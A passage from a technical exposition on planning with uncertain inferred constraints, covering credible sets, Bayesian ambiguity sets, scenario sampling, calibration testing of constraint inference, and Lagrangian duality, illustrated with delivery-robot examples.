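The second term is largest when u points in the same direction as Σ^(1/2) d and has length κ. The worst-case cost over the ellipsoid is therefore

m·d + κ‖Σ^(1/2) d‖

where the double bars denote length. If the posterior is Gaussian, the cost of any single policy also has a Gaussian distribution, with mean m·d and standard deviation ‖Σ^(1/2) d‖. A Gaussian quantity exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations only 5% of the time, so κ = 1.645 is enough to keep one policy's violation probability at 5%.

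An ellipsoid that holds 95% of the posterior needs a larger κ, because it must contain most cost vectors in every direction at once. In n dimensions, the squared length of u has a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, and κ is the square root of that distribution's 95% point. The average squared length is n, so κ grows roughly as the square root of n.

Suppose a trip along a shortcut has an expected cost of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the weekly budget is 10. For x trips a week, the constraint is x(1 + 0.2κ) ≤ 10. With κ = 1.645, the robot can make 7.5 trips a week on average. The table shows what happens if the designer covers a 95% ellipsoid instead.

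| Uncertain costs | κ for 95% coverage | Trips allowed | Violation probability at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 7.2 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 6.7 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 4.28 | 5.4 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 11.15 | 3.1 | less than 10⁻²⁸ |

The other 99 costs in the last row could belong to streets that the robot never uses. Including them in the model cuts the robot's trips from 7.2 to 3.1, even if they have nothing to do with the shortcut. The designer still asks for 95% coverage but gets a policy whose violation probability is effectively zero.

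Other shapes distribute the caution differently. The designer could instead give each of the 100 costs its own upper limit, 3.29 standard deviations above the mean. Each cost then has a 0.05% chance of exceeding its limit, so all 100 stay within their limits with probability at least 95%. For a robot that uses only the shortcut, this box is much more lenient than the ellipsoid, since κ falls from 11.15 to 3.29. But for a robot that divides its trips equally among 100 streets with independent and equally uncertain costs, the box is equivalent to κ = 32.9. It is this strict because it includes the case where all 100 costs are at their upper limits at once, although high and low costs would mostly cancel out. The same two policies can therefore be ranked in opposite orders under two sets that each contain about 95% of the posterior.

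### Protecting one policy instead of all of them

The ellipsoid with κ = 1.645 contains only about 1.2% of a 10-dimensional Gaussian posterior. Yet any policy that satisfies the constraint for every cost vector in it has a violation probability of at most 5%. The δ bound for credible sets is correct, but it gives only a sufficient condition.

To see why, call a policy admissible if it satisfies every cost vector in the chosen set. A 95% credible set guarantees that

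Pr(c·d ≤ b for every admissible d) ≥ 0.95

where c is the true cost vector and the probability comes from the posterior. A robot that will use one policy needs only that

for every admissible d, Pr(c·d ≤ b) ≥ 0.95

The first statement requires all the admissible policies to satisfy a single true constraint at once, while the second allows each policy to fail under a different 5% of the posterior. The difference can be large. Each of the 20 cells is safe to cross with probability 0.95, but the probability that all 20 are safe is only 0.358.

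Gupta (2015), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, bases a method on the second statement. Distributionally robust optimisation means planning for every probability distribution in some set, called an ambiguity set. For example, a shop that doesn't know the distribution of demand might want to keep the chance of running out of stock low under every plausible distribution. The same mathematics applies to inferred constraints if the unknown cost vector replaces the unknown distribution.

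Gupta's central condition on a convex set is that, for each direction v, the largest value of v·c over the set is at least the 95th percentile of v·c under the posterior. A convex set gives the second guarantee for every linear constraint exactly when it meets this condition. For a Gaussian posterior, the ellipsoid with κ = 1.645 meets it with equality in every direction, so every other convex set that meets it must contain the ellipsoid.

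In the Bayesian calculation, the quoted 5% risk remains valid even when the planner searches through many policies and picks the best one. The data are fixed, and only the true constraint is uncertain. The planner's choice depends on the data alone, so it provides no further information about the constraint.

The guarantee can fail if the choice depends on further information. Gupta proves this and gives the example of using extra data to choose between equally good solutions. Suppose someone who knows the rules wants the robot to fail and picks the cell it crosses. Each crossing has a 5% risk under the robot's posterior, but there's a 64% chance that at least one cell is off limits, in which case that person can pick it.

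The first statement also matters when a robot will use many policies. If the robot crosses a different one of the 20 cells on each of 20 jobs, every job meets the 5% limit, but the robot has a 64% chance of breaking the constraint at least once. Planning with a credible set would have kept the chance of any violation across all the jobs below 5%. A designer who computes the set once and reuses it for years has good reason to accept the extra caution, though it seems hard to justify for one fixed policy.

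A frequentist guarantee, which concerns how a method performs over repeated datasets with the truth held fixed, leaves less room to use a smaller set. Gupta proves that a convex set can give this guarantee for all linear constraints only if it is a full confidence region, the frequentist counterpart of a credible set. With enough data, however, the smaller Bayesian sets also limit the violation rate over repeated datasets if the constraints are linear, the true problem has a unique solution and some technical conditions hold.

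### How much smaller Bayesian ambiguity sets can be

Posteriors are often not Gaussian, so Gupta also builds a set that works for any posterior with a known mean and covariance. It is the same ellipsoid with

κ = √((1 − δ)/δ)

This follows from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, by which the probability that a random quantity exceeds its mean by k or more standard deviations is at most 1/(1 + k²). For δ = 0.05, κ is √19, or 4.36, in any number of dimensions. That is slightly more than the corresponding value for a Gaussian 95% credible set in 10 dimensions (4.28) but much less than the value in 100 dimensions (11.15).

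When the unknown is a list of probabilities for a finite number of outcomes, Gupta offers a tighter set. It contains every list close enough to the posterior mean in relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The table compares both sets with credible sets. A value of 2 means that, with plenty of data, the set is twice as wide as the smallest convex set that gives the guarantee.

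| Violation probability allowed | From mean and covariance | From relative entropy | Credible set, 5 dimensions | Credible set, 10 dimensions | Credible set, 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.65 | 1.49 | 2.02 | 2.60 | 3.41 |
| 1% | 4.28 | 1.30 | 1.67 | 2.07 | 2.63 |
| 0.1% | 10.23 | 1.20 | 1.47 | 1.76 | 2.18 |

In 20 dimensions, at a strict limit of 0.1%, the set built from the mean and covariance is more than four times as wide as a credible set, because it has to allow for posteriors with very heavy tails. It would therefore be a poor choice for constraints that protect people, where the designer wants δ to be very small, unless the cost vector has hundreds of dimensions or its distribution is unknown.

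Gupta tested the sets by choosing portfolios from 12 industry funds, using their returns from March 1998 to December 2014. For each month, the method used the previous 36 months of returns to choose a portfolio whose average loss in the worst 10% of months should not exceed 6%. The table gives the results for the two Bayesian sets, the same two sets enlarged to confidence regions, and a planner that treated the past returns as the true distribution.

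| Set | Average monthly return | Average loss in the worst 10% of months |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and covariance | 0.40% | 4.93% |
| Relative entropy | 0.41% | 5.95% |
| Mean and covariance, enlarged | −0.02% | 0.09% |
| Relative entropy, enlarged | −0.04% | 0.05% |
| None (past returns only) | 0.52% | 8.72% |

With the enlarged sets, the planner was so cautious that it often invested nothing, much as full coverage made the delivery robot take route D. With the smaller sets, it kept the loss under the limit and still earned about four-fifths as much as the planner that ignored uncertainty. This result comes from a single stretch of history, and the 5.95% loss was close to the limit. But in 1,000 simulated repetitions with known true returns and a 3% limit, the smaller sets also kept the risk within the limit at least 90% of the time, the guarantee Gupta had asked for.

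### What carries over to constraints

Gupta's results apply directly to an unknown cost vector with a positive budget, because the cost c·d is linear in c. But the guarantee covers only one constraint at a time, so a robot with ten budgets and a 5% risk on each could have a total risk as high as 50%. Limiting each risk to 0.5% caps the total at 5%. With a Gaussian posterior, this raises κ from 1.645 to 2.58, well below the 4.28 for a 10-dimensional credible set.

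The advantage disappears for some constraints that aren't linear in the unknown parameter. Gupta proves this for a constraint on the squared distance from it. Suppose a drone must stay within radio range of a transmitter whose position is uncertain. If the drone hovers at the most likely position, it has a connection whenever the transmitter is within range in any direction. For a 95% chance of a connection, the range has to cover a ball that holds 95% of the posterior, so here even a single policy needs a credible set.

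Prohibitions are harder still to handle. If every cell has some chance of being off limits, the posterior mean puts a positive cost on every cell. A robot with a budget of zero must then avoid them all if its credible set is centred on the mean, even if the set contains only the mean.

Gupta also shows that a smallest convex set exists only if the 95% point of v·c is a convex function of the direction v. The 20 cells fail this test. The 95% point is zero for cell 7 alone and for cell 8 alone, but one for the two together, because the probability that both are allowed is only 0.9025. There are 20 equally good ways to leave one cell open, and none of the resulting sets is contained in all the others. The designer has to choose which hypotheses to drop, as in the mixed-integer program.

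### Sets fitted to the policy when dynamics are uncertain

In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russel (2019) make a similar argument for robots that are uncertain where their actions will lead. They want a lower bound on a policy's return that holds with 95% posterior probability. The usual method finds a credible set of transition probabilities for each state and action, then assumes the worst member of each set.

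They give two reasons why this is too cautious. A credible set provides a bound that holds for every possible value function (the expected future reward from each state) at once. The bound also holds for every policy, although the robot will use only the one the planner returns. Neither protection is necessary if the bound holds for the value function the planner computes.

Let p be the unknown vector of probabilities of reaching each next state, and let v be the value function, so the expected value of the next state is p·v. Let g be the number that p·v exceeds with the required posterior probability. A set gives a valid bound for v if it contains at least one vector whose expected value is g or lower, because the lowest expected value in the set is then no higher than g. The set doesn't have to contain the true vector or hold any particular share of the posterior probability.

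The right set depends on the value function v, which itself depends on the set. Petrik and Russel's algorithm starts from a guess at v and builds the smallest set of a simple shape that gives a valid bound for it. It then finds the best policy for that set and checks whether the bound also holds for the new value function. If it doesn't, the algorithm builds a set that works for every value function tried so far and repeats the check. This loop may never end, in which case the designer can fall back on credible sets for the states and actions that still fail the check.

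The first test of the algorithm used a single action with five possible outcomes and 200 simulated datasets of each size. A bound with a 95% guarantee should fail about 5% of the time. The bound never failed with credible sets and failed about 5% of the time with the fitted sets. In two full planning problems, swimming up or down a river with a current and controlling a species' growing population, the fitted sets gave tighter bounds than the credible sets, but these bounds never failed, so the fitted sets were still too cautious.

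Part of that caution comes from how the method divides the risk. To get a 95% guarantee for a problem with S states and A actions, it limits the risk to 0.05/(S × A) for each state-action pair. With 100 pairs, the risk for each is 0.05%, which for a Gaussian quantity means a margin of 3.29 standard deviations instead of 1.645. Uncertain constraints with known dynamics don't require this division, because the policy's total cost is a single linear function of the unknown cost vector and one margin covers it. The more useful lesson for constraints is that a designer can fit the credible set to the policies the planner is likely to choose.

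### Enforcing a random sample of constraints

A designer can also avoid choosing a shape. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain Convex Programs*, draw constraints at random and find the best solution that satisfies all of them. They prove that with enough draws, the solution breaks only a small portion of the constraints that weren't drawn. If the draws come from the posterior, that portion is the violation probability.

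Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a simple formula for the number of draws N. Let n be the number of quantities that the planner can adjust. The violation probability is at most δ, with confidence 1 − η, if

N ≥ (2/δ)(ln(1/η) + n)

The confidence level is needed because the draws might be unrepresentative. A high confidence level requires few extra draws, since η appears inside a logarithm. In their example, a design problem with three adjustable quantities (two controller settings and an upper bound on the cost) needs 5,206 draws for δ = 0.01 and η = 10⁻¹⁰. The result requires independent draws and a convex problem. Planning with known dynamics and linear costs is convex when the robot can randomise.

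The number of hypotheses doesn't appear in the formula, so the method works just as well for a million hypotheses or a continuous range of them. The required number of draws does grow with the size of the planning problem. An occupancy measure for 10 states with two actions each has 20 entries, but the flow conditions fix 10 of them, which leaves n = 10. With δ = 0.05 and η = 10⁻⁶, the designer needs 953 draws. With 100 states and four actions each, n is 300 and the designer needs 12,553 draws.

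The formula overstates the number of draws needed. *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Robust Convex Programs* (Campi and Garatti, 2007) derives a tighter condition that is exact for one class of problems, so no general bound can improve on it. With one adjustable quantity, the condition reduces to (1 − δ)^N ≤ η. For δ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, this requires 90 draws, compared with 225 under the simple formula.

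The theorem limits how many constraints the solution can break, but a solution may break far fewer. With the 20 cells, each draw forbids any given cell with probability 0.05. After 100 draws, there's an 11% chance that at least one cell is still open. A robot that enforces 953 draws will almost certainly avoid all 20 cells, as it did with the 95% set of the most probable hypotheses, and not use its 5% allowance.

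On a finite list of hypotheses, drawing N samples works like an absolute probability threshold of about 1/N, but with a gradual cutoff. For the four routes, the formula requires 305 draws when δ = 0.05 and η = 0.01. With that many draws, a hypothesis with a probability of 0.01 has a 95% chance of being in the sample, while one with a probability of 0.0001 has a 3% chance. The sample will almost certainly include h4, so the robot takes route D.

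Sampling does better with continuous costs. For a policy chosen in advance, the highest cost among 953 draws from a Gaussian posterior is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. That is stricter than the 1.645 required for a single policy, but for a long cost vector it is much more lenient than a credible ellipsoid. The planner, however, chooses its policy after the draws are made and tends to choose one whose sampled costs happen to be low. This is easier when it has more quantities to adjust, so the number of draws, N, must grow with the number of quantities, n.

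The formula doesn't apply to a robot that must pick a single route, because that problem isn't convex. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extend the approach to such cases by assessing the guarantee after finding the solution, based on how few of the draws would have been enough to produce it. When the robot has only K routes to choose from, a simpler argument works. A route whose violation probability exceeds δ has a probability of less than (1 − δ)^N of showing no violation in N draws, so the chance that any such route shows none is less than K(1 − δ)^N. For four routes, a 5% limit on violation probability and 99% confidence, 117 draws are enough. A million routes would need only about 360.

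## Whether the posterior can be trusted to contain the true constraint

All of these calculations treat the posterior as correct. A 95% credible set has a 95% chance of containing the true constraint only if that constraint is among the hypotheses, the prior is right, the likelihood correctly describes how the demonstrators behave, and the algorithm computes the posterior accurately. The posterior alone does not show when one of these conditions fails, because its probabilities add up to 1 even if every hypothesis is wrong.

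### A true constraint that isn't on the list

The delivery robot's designers left out combinations of bans to keep the list short. Suppose the customer forbids both route A and route B. A person who obeys this rule, and otherwise behaves as the robot's model assumes, takes route C on 69% of trips and route D on the rest. The robot watches 20 trips, 14 by C and 6 by D.

The trips by C rule out h4, the ban on C. Each trip multiplies the odds of h2 (the ban on A) against h3 (the ban on B) by 1.27, because closing A removes a more tempting route than closing B does. After 20 trips, h2 has a probability of 0.995 and h3 0.005. Even a 99% credible set contains only h2, so the robot takes route B. It calculates a violation probability of 0.005 but breaks the true constraint, h3, on every trip.

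More data would only raise the probability the robot assigns to h2. A posterior concentrates on the hypothesis whose predictions come closest to the demonstrators' behaviour, however poor those predictions are. In this case the designer could detect the problem by checking h2's predictions against the demonstrations. Under h2, people should take route B on 56% of trips, and the chance that nobody takes it in 20 trips is less than one in ten million.

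Covering the whole consistent set would have kept the robot safe. That set still includes both h2 and h3, so the robot would avoid A and B and take C. Full coverage protects against any combination of the prohibitions in the set, but not against a type of rule that nobody thought of, such as a ban on route C after 9 pm.

A longer list of hypotheses can lead to overfitting. Scobee and Sastry warn that if the hypotheses include every possible set of forbidden state-action pairs, the best-fitting one forbids every pair that nobody demonstrated. They instead add one forbidden state, action or feature at a time, and stop when the fit improves by less than a chosen threshold. With a very low threshold and fewer than 10 demonstrations, their algorithm could match the data closely while choosing many false constraints.

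They also tested the algorithm on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. It detected the obstacle but missed some of its cells and added three spurious constraints. The constraints it found made the missed cells an unlikely choice for someone on the same walk, but a robot starting from somewhere else might still enter them.

### Demonstrators who don't fit the model

The likelihood can be wrong even if the list is complete. With β set to 0.2, h2 had a probability of 0.73 after five trips by route D, and the 95% credible set contained h1, h2 and h3. If the designer sets β to 1, which assumes a much more reliable reward-seeker, h2 has a probability of 0.9999 after the same five trips. The 95% set then contains only h2, and the robot switches from route C to route B.

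An overconfident likelihood exaggerates the differences between hypotheses, so fewer of them make up 95% of the posterior and the credible set excludes the rest. A designer who is unsure of β can build a 95% set for each plausible value and plan for every hypothesis in any of these sets. If one of the values is right, the combined set contains at least 95% of the correct posterior's probability.

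The reward, which most methods take as known, can be wrong too. If someone takes route D because they enjoy the view, the robot will tend to attribute the detour to a ban. The false ban reduces the reward the robot earns and takes probability away from real bans.

Simulations often can't reveal these errors, because the simulated demonstrators follow the same model that the algorithm assumes. This was true in Scobee and Sastry's grid world and in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*. The second paper notes that human experts may judge risk differently than its model assumes, and leaves the question to future work.

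### Correlated demonstrations

Suppose exactly one of two rules holds, and the robot considers them equally probable. Either robots may not cross the lawn, or they may not use the private road. A courier then takes a route that is twice as probable under the lawn rule as under the road rule. The odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of the lawn rule.

Nine more couriers take the same route. If the designer treats all ten trips as independent, each one doubles the odds against the road rule, which reach 2¹⁰ (1,024) to 1. The rule's probability falls to about 0.001, so even a 99.9% credible set leaves it out and the robot may use the private road. But if all ten couriers followed the same satnav, the last nine trips add no information and the odds should still be 2 to 1. The road rule then has a probability of one third, and a 95% set must include it.

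Scobee and Sastry make this independence assumption when they multiply the probabilities of the demonstrations. Real couriers probably fall between the two extremes, since they share training and maps but make some choices independently. The designer can correct for this by raising the likelihood to a power below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. A power of one tenth turns 1,024 to 1 back into 2 to 1. The designer has to guess the power, and guessing too low makes the robot rely more on its prior, which is the safer mistake if the prior is spread out.

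The preference-based method of Papadimitriou and Brown has a similar problem within a single dataset, because it counts every pair of demonstrations from different groups as a separate comparison. Two of their tests used three groups of 60 demonstrations, which gives 10,800 comparisons from 180 demonstrations. If each comparison favoured one hypothesis by 0.1%, the combined odds would be about 49,000 to 1. With 180 independent comparisons of the same strength, they would be 1.2 to 1. One demonstration in the wrong group would also distort 120 comparisons. Counting every pair separately may do little harm to an estimate of the most probable constraint, but it could make a credible set far too small.

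### One bad demonstration

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm never infers a constraint that a demonstration breaks. Let Ξ_C be the set of trajectories that constraint C would forbid, and let P(Ξ_C) be the probability that someone who didn't have to obey C would follow one of them. The algorithm solves

maximise P(Ξ_C) subject to no demonstration being in Ξ_C

The best constraint therefore forbids as much of the expected behaviour as possible without forbidding anything that a demonstrator did.

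Suppose 99 couriers walk around a lawn and one careless courier crosses it. Under this rule, a ban on crossing the lawn is impossible, and the algorithm may settle for a weaker constraint. Now suppose the designer assumes that each courier has a 1% chance of breaking a ban, and that 30% would cross the lawn if there were no ban. The same 100 trips then favour the ban by

(0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01) / (0.7⁹⁹ × 0.3)

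or about 27 trillion to 1. Even if correlation reduced the 100 trips to the equivalent of ten, by the one-tenth power used earlier, the odds would still be 22 to 1. The strict rule discards a constraint that the evidence strongly supports.

Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method needs demonstrations with no violations at all, and suggest relaxing this in future work.

Chance constraints don't remove the problem. The algorithm in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* sets the permitted risk of entering a state as low as it can without ruling out any demonstration, so the riskiest demonstrated step determines the limit. If 99 couriers never take a step with more than a 2% chance of slipping into a flowerbed, and one takes a step with a 20% chance, the algorithm sets the limit at 20%.

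### Errors in computing the posterior

Even if the hypotheses and the likelihood are right, the computed posterior may be wrong. Papadimitriou and Brown use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves at random among the hypotheses and, in the long run, spends time at each in proportion to its probability. Each move of their sampler switches one constraint on or off, or changes the size of one penalty.

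Such a sampler has to pass through a hypothesis with both rules or one with neither to get from the lawn rule to the road rule. If both of these hypotheses are 49,000 times less probable than the starting point, the sampler will usually need tens of thousands of attempts to get across. A shorter run may find only the rule it started near, even if the other is just as probable. Counting each demonstration many times makes this failure more likely because the hypotheses in between then look even less probable.

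Other methods replace the exact posterior with a simpler distribution. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a variational method of this kind for large continuous problems, on the grounds that a single estimate of the constraint may be inaccurate.

Variational approximations can be too narrow. Suppose two parameters have a Gaussian posterior with a correlation of 0.9, and the approximation treats them as independent. A common way of fitting it gives each parameter only 44% of its true standard deviation. A 95% interval for either parameter, computed from the approximation, holds about 61% of the true posterior.

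### Accuracy in the published experiments

Papadimitriou and colleagues designed their Bayesian method to learn from suboptimal demonstrations, partial trajectories and even separate state-action pairs. They report that it inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods and produced safer policies as a result.

In one of Papadimitriou and Brown's tests of the later preference-based method, a point moved across a plane with two regions to avoid, with penalties of 10 and 100. The later method correctly identified which two of the four features were constraints, while an earlier Bayesian preference method did not. The later method underestimated the larger penalty at first, but its estimate improved when the simulated expert added that the gap between the bad and very bad groups was about four times the gap between the good and bad groups.

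In two further tests, simulated robots ran forwards and received a penalty for passing an unknown limit. The table compares results from the preference-based method and an earlier method, inverse constraint learning, averaged over five random seeds.

| Simulated robot | True limit | Mean squared error, preference-based | Mean squared error, earlier method | Run time, preference-based | Run time, earlier method |
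|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8 | 0.073 | 69.74 | 3,298 s | 20,650 s |
| Ant | 10 | 0.20 | 103.37 | 3,165 s | 22,703 s |

Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 0.27 and 0.45 for the preference-based method, compared with 8.4 and 10.2 for the earlier one. The earlier method tended to place the limit near the robot's starting position. However, the two methods received different information. The preference-based method received 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations, sorted into groups, while the earlier method received 200 supposedly good ones, some of which broke the constraint.

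Coverage is how often a credible set contains the true constraint. These errors and the improvements that Papadimitriou and colleagues report do not test it. The errors in the table measure only how far the single most probable limit is from the true one. If the 95% credible interval extended only 0.1 on either side of the most probable limit, a typical error of 0.27 would put the true limit outside the interval, even though the estimate was very good.

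### Inference at a chosen confidence level

Liu and colleagues list robust optimisation, a generative model and confidence-aware estimation among the approaches to constraint inference published in 2024. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents the confidence-aware method. The user chooses a confidence level λ, and the method is designed to return a constraint at least as strict as the true one with probability λ.

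The researchers explain it with a car changing lanes. Let φ be the fraction of people who would judge a particular manoeuvre safe. A neural network compares the manoeuvre with the experts' demonstrations and produces a Beta distribution (a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1) for φ. The method then picks a value φ* low enough that the true φ should exceed it with probability λ.

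For example, if the Beta distribution has parameters 10 and 1, φ* is 0.89 at 70% confidence and 0.79 at 90%. The lower score makes the constraint stricter. With parameters 20 and 1, which represent more evidence that the manoeuvre is safe, the values rise to 0.94 and 0.89. More demonstrations can therefore relax the constraint at the same confidence level. If the resulting policy still earns too little reward, the user knows to collect more demonstrations or accept a lower confidence level.

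Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues support their claim with experiments rather than a coverage theorem, and they state that they can't guarantee that the policy obeys the true constraint. The training objective doesn't seem to ensure that the stated confidence is correct either. It favours networks whose φ* makes the demonstrations probable, and a flexible network could produce much the same φ* at 70% and 90% confidence by adjusting the Beta distribution.

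The confidence level also applies to one manoeuvre at a time, but a constraint is at least as strict as the true one only if it is strict enough for every manoeuvre. If the errors for 20 manoeuvres were independent, 70% confidence in each would give less than a 0.1% chance that all 20 were strict enough.

The experiments used five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks, with 50 repetitions of each. At 70% confidence, fewer than 30% of trajectories broke the true constraint for four of the five robots. The exception was a pendulum task that was difficult for every method. In a separate test on one robot, the researchers tried confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The violation rate met the target at every level, and both the violation rate and the reward fell as the confidence level rose.

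These results suggest that λ is a useful control for caution. They are weaker evidence that a learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one 70% of the time. For example, the method would still pass the test if the learned constraint were slightly too loose in every repetition and 20% of trajectories broke the true constraint as a result. The researchers also trained the simulated experts with the true constraints and kept only the trajectories that obeyed them. They list this reliance on infallible experts as a limitation.

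They also measured calibration more directly. For each simulated robot, they took 500 trajectories, half of which obeyed the true constraint, and sorted them into five bins by the network's estimate of how likely each was to be allowed. They then compared the estimates in each bin with the share of its trajectories that were allowed. The average gap was smaller than that of the variational method from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in four of the five tasks and similar in the pendulum task. This tests the probabilities for individual trajectories under one true constraint per robot, so it can't show how often a set of hypotheses would contain the true constraint across many tasks.

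### Credibility and coverage

A 90% credible set contains 90% of the posterior probability given one particular dataset. This differs from 90% frequentist coverage, which means that the procedure would include the true constraint in at least 90% of repeated datasets, whichever constraint is true.

The four-route robot shows how much they can differ. Suppose it watches one trip and builds a 90% credible set by adding hypotheses in order, starting with the most probable. The table gives the posterior for each route it might see.

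| Route observed | h1 (no ban) | h2 (ban on A) | h3 (ban on B) | h4 (ban on C) | 90% credible set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.07 | h1, h3 |
| B | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.06 | h1, h2 |
| C | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | h1, h2, h3 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | h1, h2, h3 |

The set always contains the true constraint if it is h1, h2 or h3, and never contains it if it is h4. The robot's claim is still correct on average, because h4 has a prior of 0.05 and the set therefore contains the true constraint for 95% of customers drawn from the prior. But if the robot moves to a town where half the customers ban route C, its 90% sets will miss the true constraint half the time.

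A frequentist designer could instead add up, for each hypothesis, the probabilities of the observed route and every route that is less probable under that hypothesis, and drop the hypothesis if the total is 10% or less. After a trip by D, this rule drops h1 and h4, which give that route probabilities of 7.5% and 9.0%, and keeps h2 and h3. The rule keeps the true hypothesis 92.5% of the time if it is h1, 91% of the time if it is h4, and always if it is h2 or h3. It doesn't need a prior, but its guarantee of keeping the true hypothesis at least 90% of the time still depends on the list of hypotheses and the demonstrator model.

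More data can narrow the gap between the two approaches if the model is right. For example, once the robot has seen one trip by A and one by B, only h1 and h4 remain, and the 90% credible set contains both. If the model is wrong, more data can instead make the robot confident in the wrong constraint, as the 20 trips did.

### What a calibration test would measure

To test calibration, one can draw a constraint from the prior, simulate demonstrators who obey it, compute the posterior and record whether the 95% credible set contains the constraint. Over many repetitions, the set should contain it at least 95% of the time. Because the simulation matches the model exactly, a clear shortfall would point to an error in the computation.

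The tester can then make the simulation violate the inference method's assumptions without changing the method. Some demonstrators could make mistakes, copy each other or care about things that the reward leaves out, and some constraints could come from outside the list. The change in coverage would show how much each assumption matters.

It would also be useful to compare the violation probability the robot calculates for its chosen policy with how often that policy breaks the true constraint. A planner searches for policies that look safe and rewarding, so it may favour those whose risk the posterior underestimates. In the example with the missing combination of bans, the calculated probability was 0.5% and the true rate was 100%.

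Such tests need many repetitions. If a method's 95% sets contained the true constraint only 80% of the time, there would still be a 0.33 probability that all five sets in a five-trial test contained it. To show with 95% confidence that sets fail less than 0.1% of the time, a tester would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Simulated demonstrators are practical for this, but they can't show whether the model fits people. In Scobee and Sastry's test with volunteers, the experimenters knew exactly where the obstacle was because they had put it there. They could check the model's fit by repeating the test with many different obstacles and rules and counting how often the credible set contains the one they chose.

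## When Lagrangian duality holds and when it fails

After a designer chooses a set of constraint hypotheses, the robot still has to find the best policy that satisfies all of them. A standard method replaces the constraints with weighted penalties subtracted from the robot's reward. With the right weights, the highest penalized total equals the highest reward the robot could get under the constraints. Such weights exist when the designer knows the dynamics, but may not exist when the dynamics are uncertain.

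### Replacing constraints with prices

Give each hypothesis h in the set C a multiplier λ_h, which can't be negative. The Lagrangian of a policy with occupancy measure d is

L(d, λ) = r·d − Σ_h λ_h (c_h·d − b_h)

The robot loses λ_h for each unit of cost above its budget under h, and gains λ_h for each unit below it. The multipliers in the KKT conditions for the trolley played the same role.

For any fixed prices, suppose the robot picks the policy that maximises L. Its total can't be lower than the reward of the best policy that satisfies every constraint. That policy is still available, and it never has to pay, because it stays within every budget. The dual problem looks for the prices that make the robot's best total as small as possible:

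min over λ ≥ 0 of max over d of L(d, λ)

The duality gap is this dual value minus the best reward under the constraints, and is never negative. Strong duality means the gap is zero. Designers like the dual because, when the dynamics are known and the multipliers are fixed, the robot only has to solve an ordinary MDP whose reward is r minus the costs weighted by their multipliers.

### A case with two hypotheses

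Suppose a robot makes one trip. It can cross a lawn for a reward of 1, use a private road for 0.6, or use a public road for 0. Crossing the lawn has a cost of 1 under h1, and using the private road has a cost of 1 under h2. The budget for expected cost is 0.4 under both, so the robot may take each shortcut with probability at most 0.4.

Let x be the probability of crossing the lawn and y the probability of using the private road. The best policy sets both to 0.4 and takes the public road the rest of the time, for a reward of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. The Lagrangian is

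L = (1 − λ₁)x + (0.6 − λ₂)y + 0.4(λ₁ + λ₂)

With multipliers λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.6, the first two terms are zero and the total is 0.64 whatever the robot does. No other multipliers give a lower total. If the best route is still worth m after the penalties are subtracted, then λ₁ is at least 1 − m and λ₂ is at least 0.6 − m, so the total is at least m + 0.4(1.6 − 2m) = 0.64 + 0.2m. The dual value is therefore 0.64 and the duality gap is zero.

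With these multipliers, all three routes give the same value of L, so the multipliers alone don't determine how the robot should divide its trips. But the correct division, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), is one of the policies that maximise L, and the budgets distinguish it from the others.

Each multiplier is the rate at which the reward rises as the budget for its hypothesis increases slightly. Raising the lawn budget from 0.4 to 0.41 adds 0.01 to the reward, and the same increase in the private-road budget adds 0.006. Larger increases add less than the multipliers predict. Dropping h1 lets the robot cross the lawn every time, which adds 0.36 to its reward. The multiplier is 1 and the budget grows by 0.6, so the predicted gain was 0.6. Dropping h2 adds 0.12, against a prediction of 0.36. The prediction is never too low, because the old multipliers still give an upper bound on the reward after the budget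 changes. A designer can therefore tell from a low multiplier that dropping a hypothesis isn't worthwhile.

These multipliers don't depend on the posterior. The multiplier for h1 is the same whether h1 has probability 0.9 or 0.05, so a designer can compare each hypothesis's multiplier with its probability. A hypothesis with a large multiplier and a low probability is a natural candidate for the mixed-integer program to switch off.

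The Lagrange multipliers aren't always unique. Suppose the designer adds a third hypothesis, under which either shortcut has a cost of 0.5 and the budget is again 0.4. Its costs are the average of those under h1 and h2, so any policy that satisfies both satisfies it too. Multipliers of 1, 0.6 and 0 still give a total of 0.64, but so do multipliers of 0.4, 0 and 1.2. The second set gives the new hypothesis the largest multiplier, which suggests that it limits the reward most, although dropping it would not increase the achievable reward.

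All this relies on the robot being able to randomise. If it must commit to one route, only the public road satisfies both hypotheses, and its reward is 0. The dual value is still 0.64, because for any fixed multipliers the best mixture of routes has no higher Lagrangian value than the best single route. The duality gap is therefore 0.64, and it closes if the robot can randomise.

### Known dynamics and infinite sets

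The same reasoning works for tasks with many steps. When the dynamics are known, a weighted average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy. If the list of hypotheses is finite, the planning problem is a linear program, which has no duality gap as long as some policy satisfies every constraint.

An infinite set, such as an ellipsoid of cost vectors, needs a further condition. Strict feasibility, also called Slater's condition, requires a policy d̂ that leaves something unspent under every hypothesis:

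c_h·d̂ ≤ b_h − ζ for every h in C, with ζ > 0

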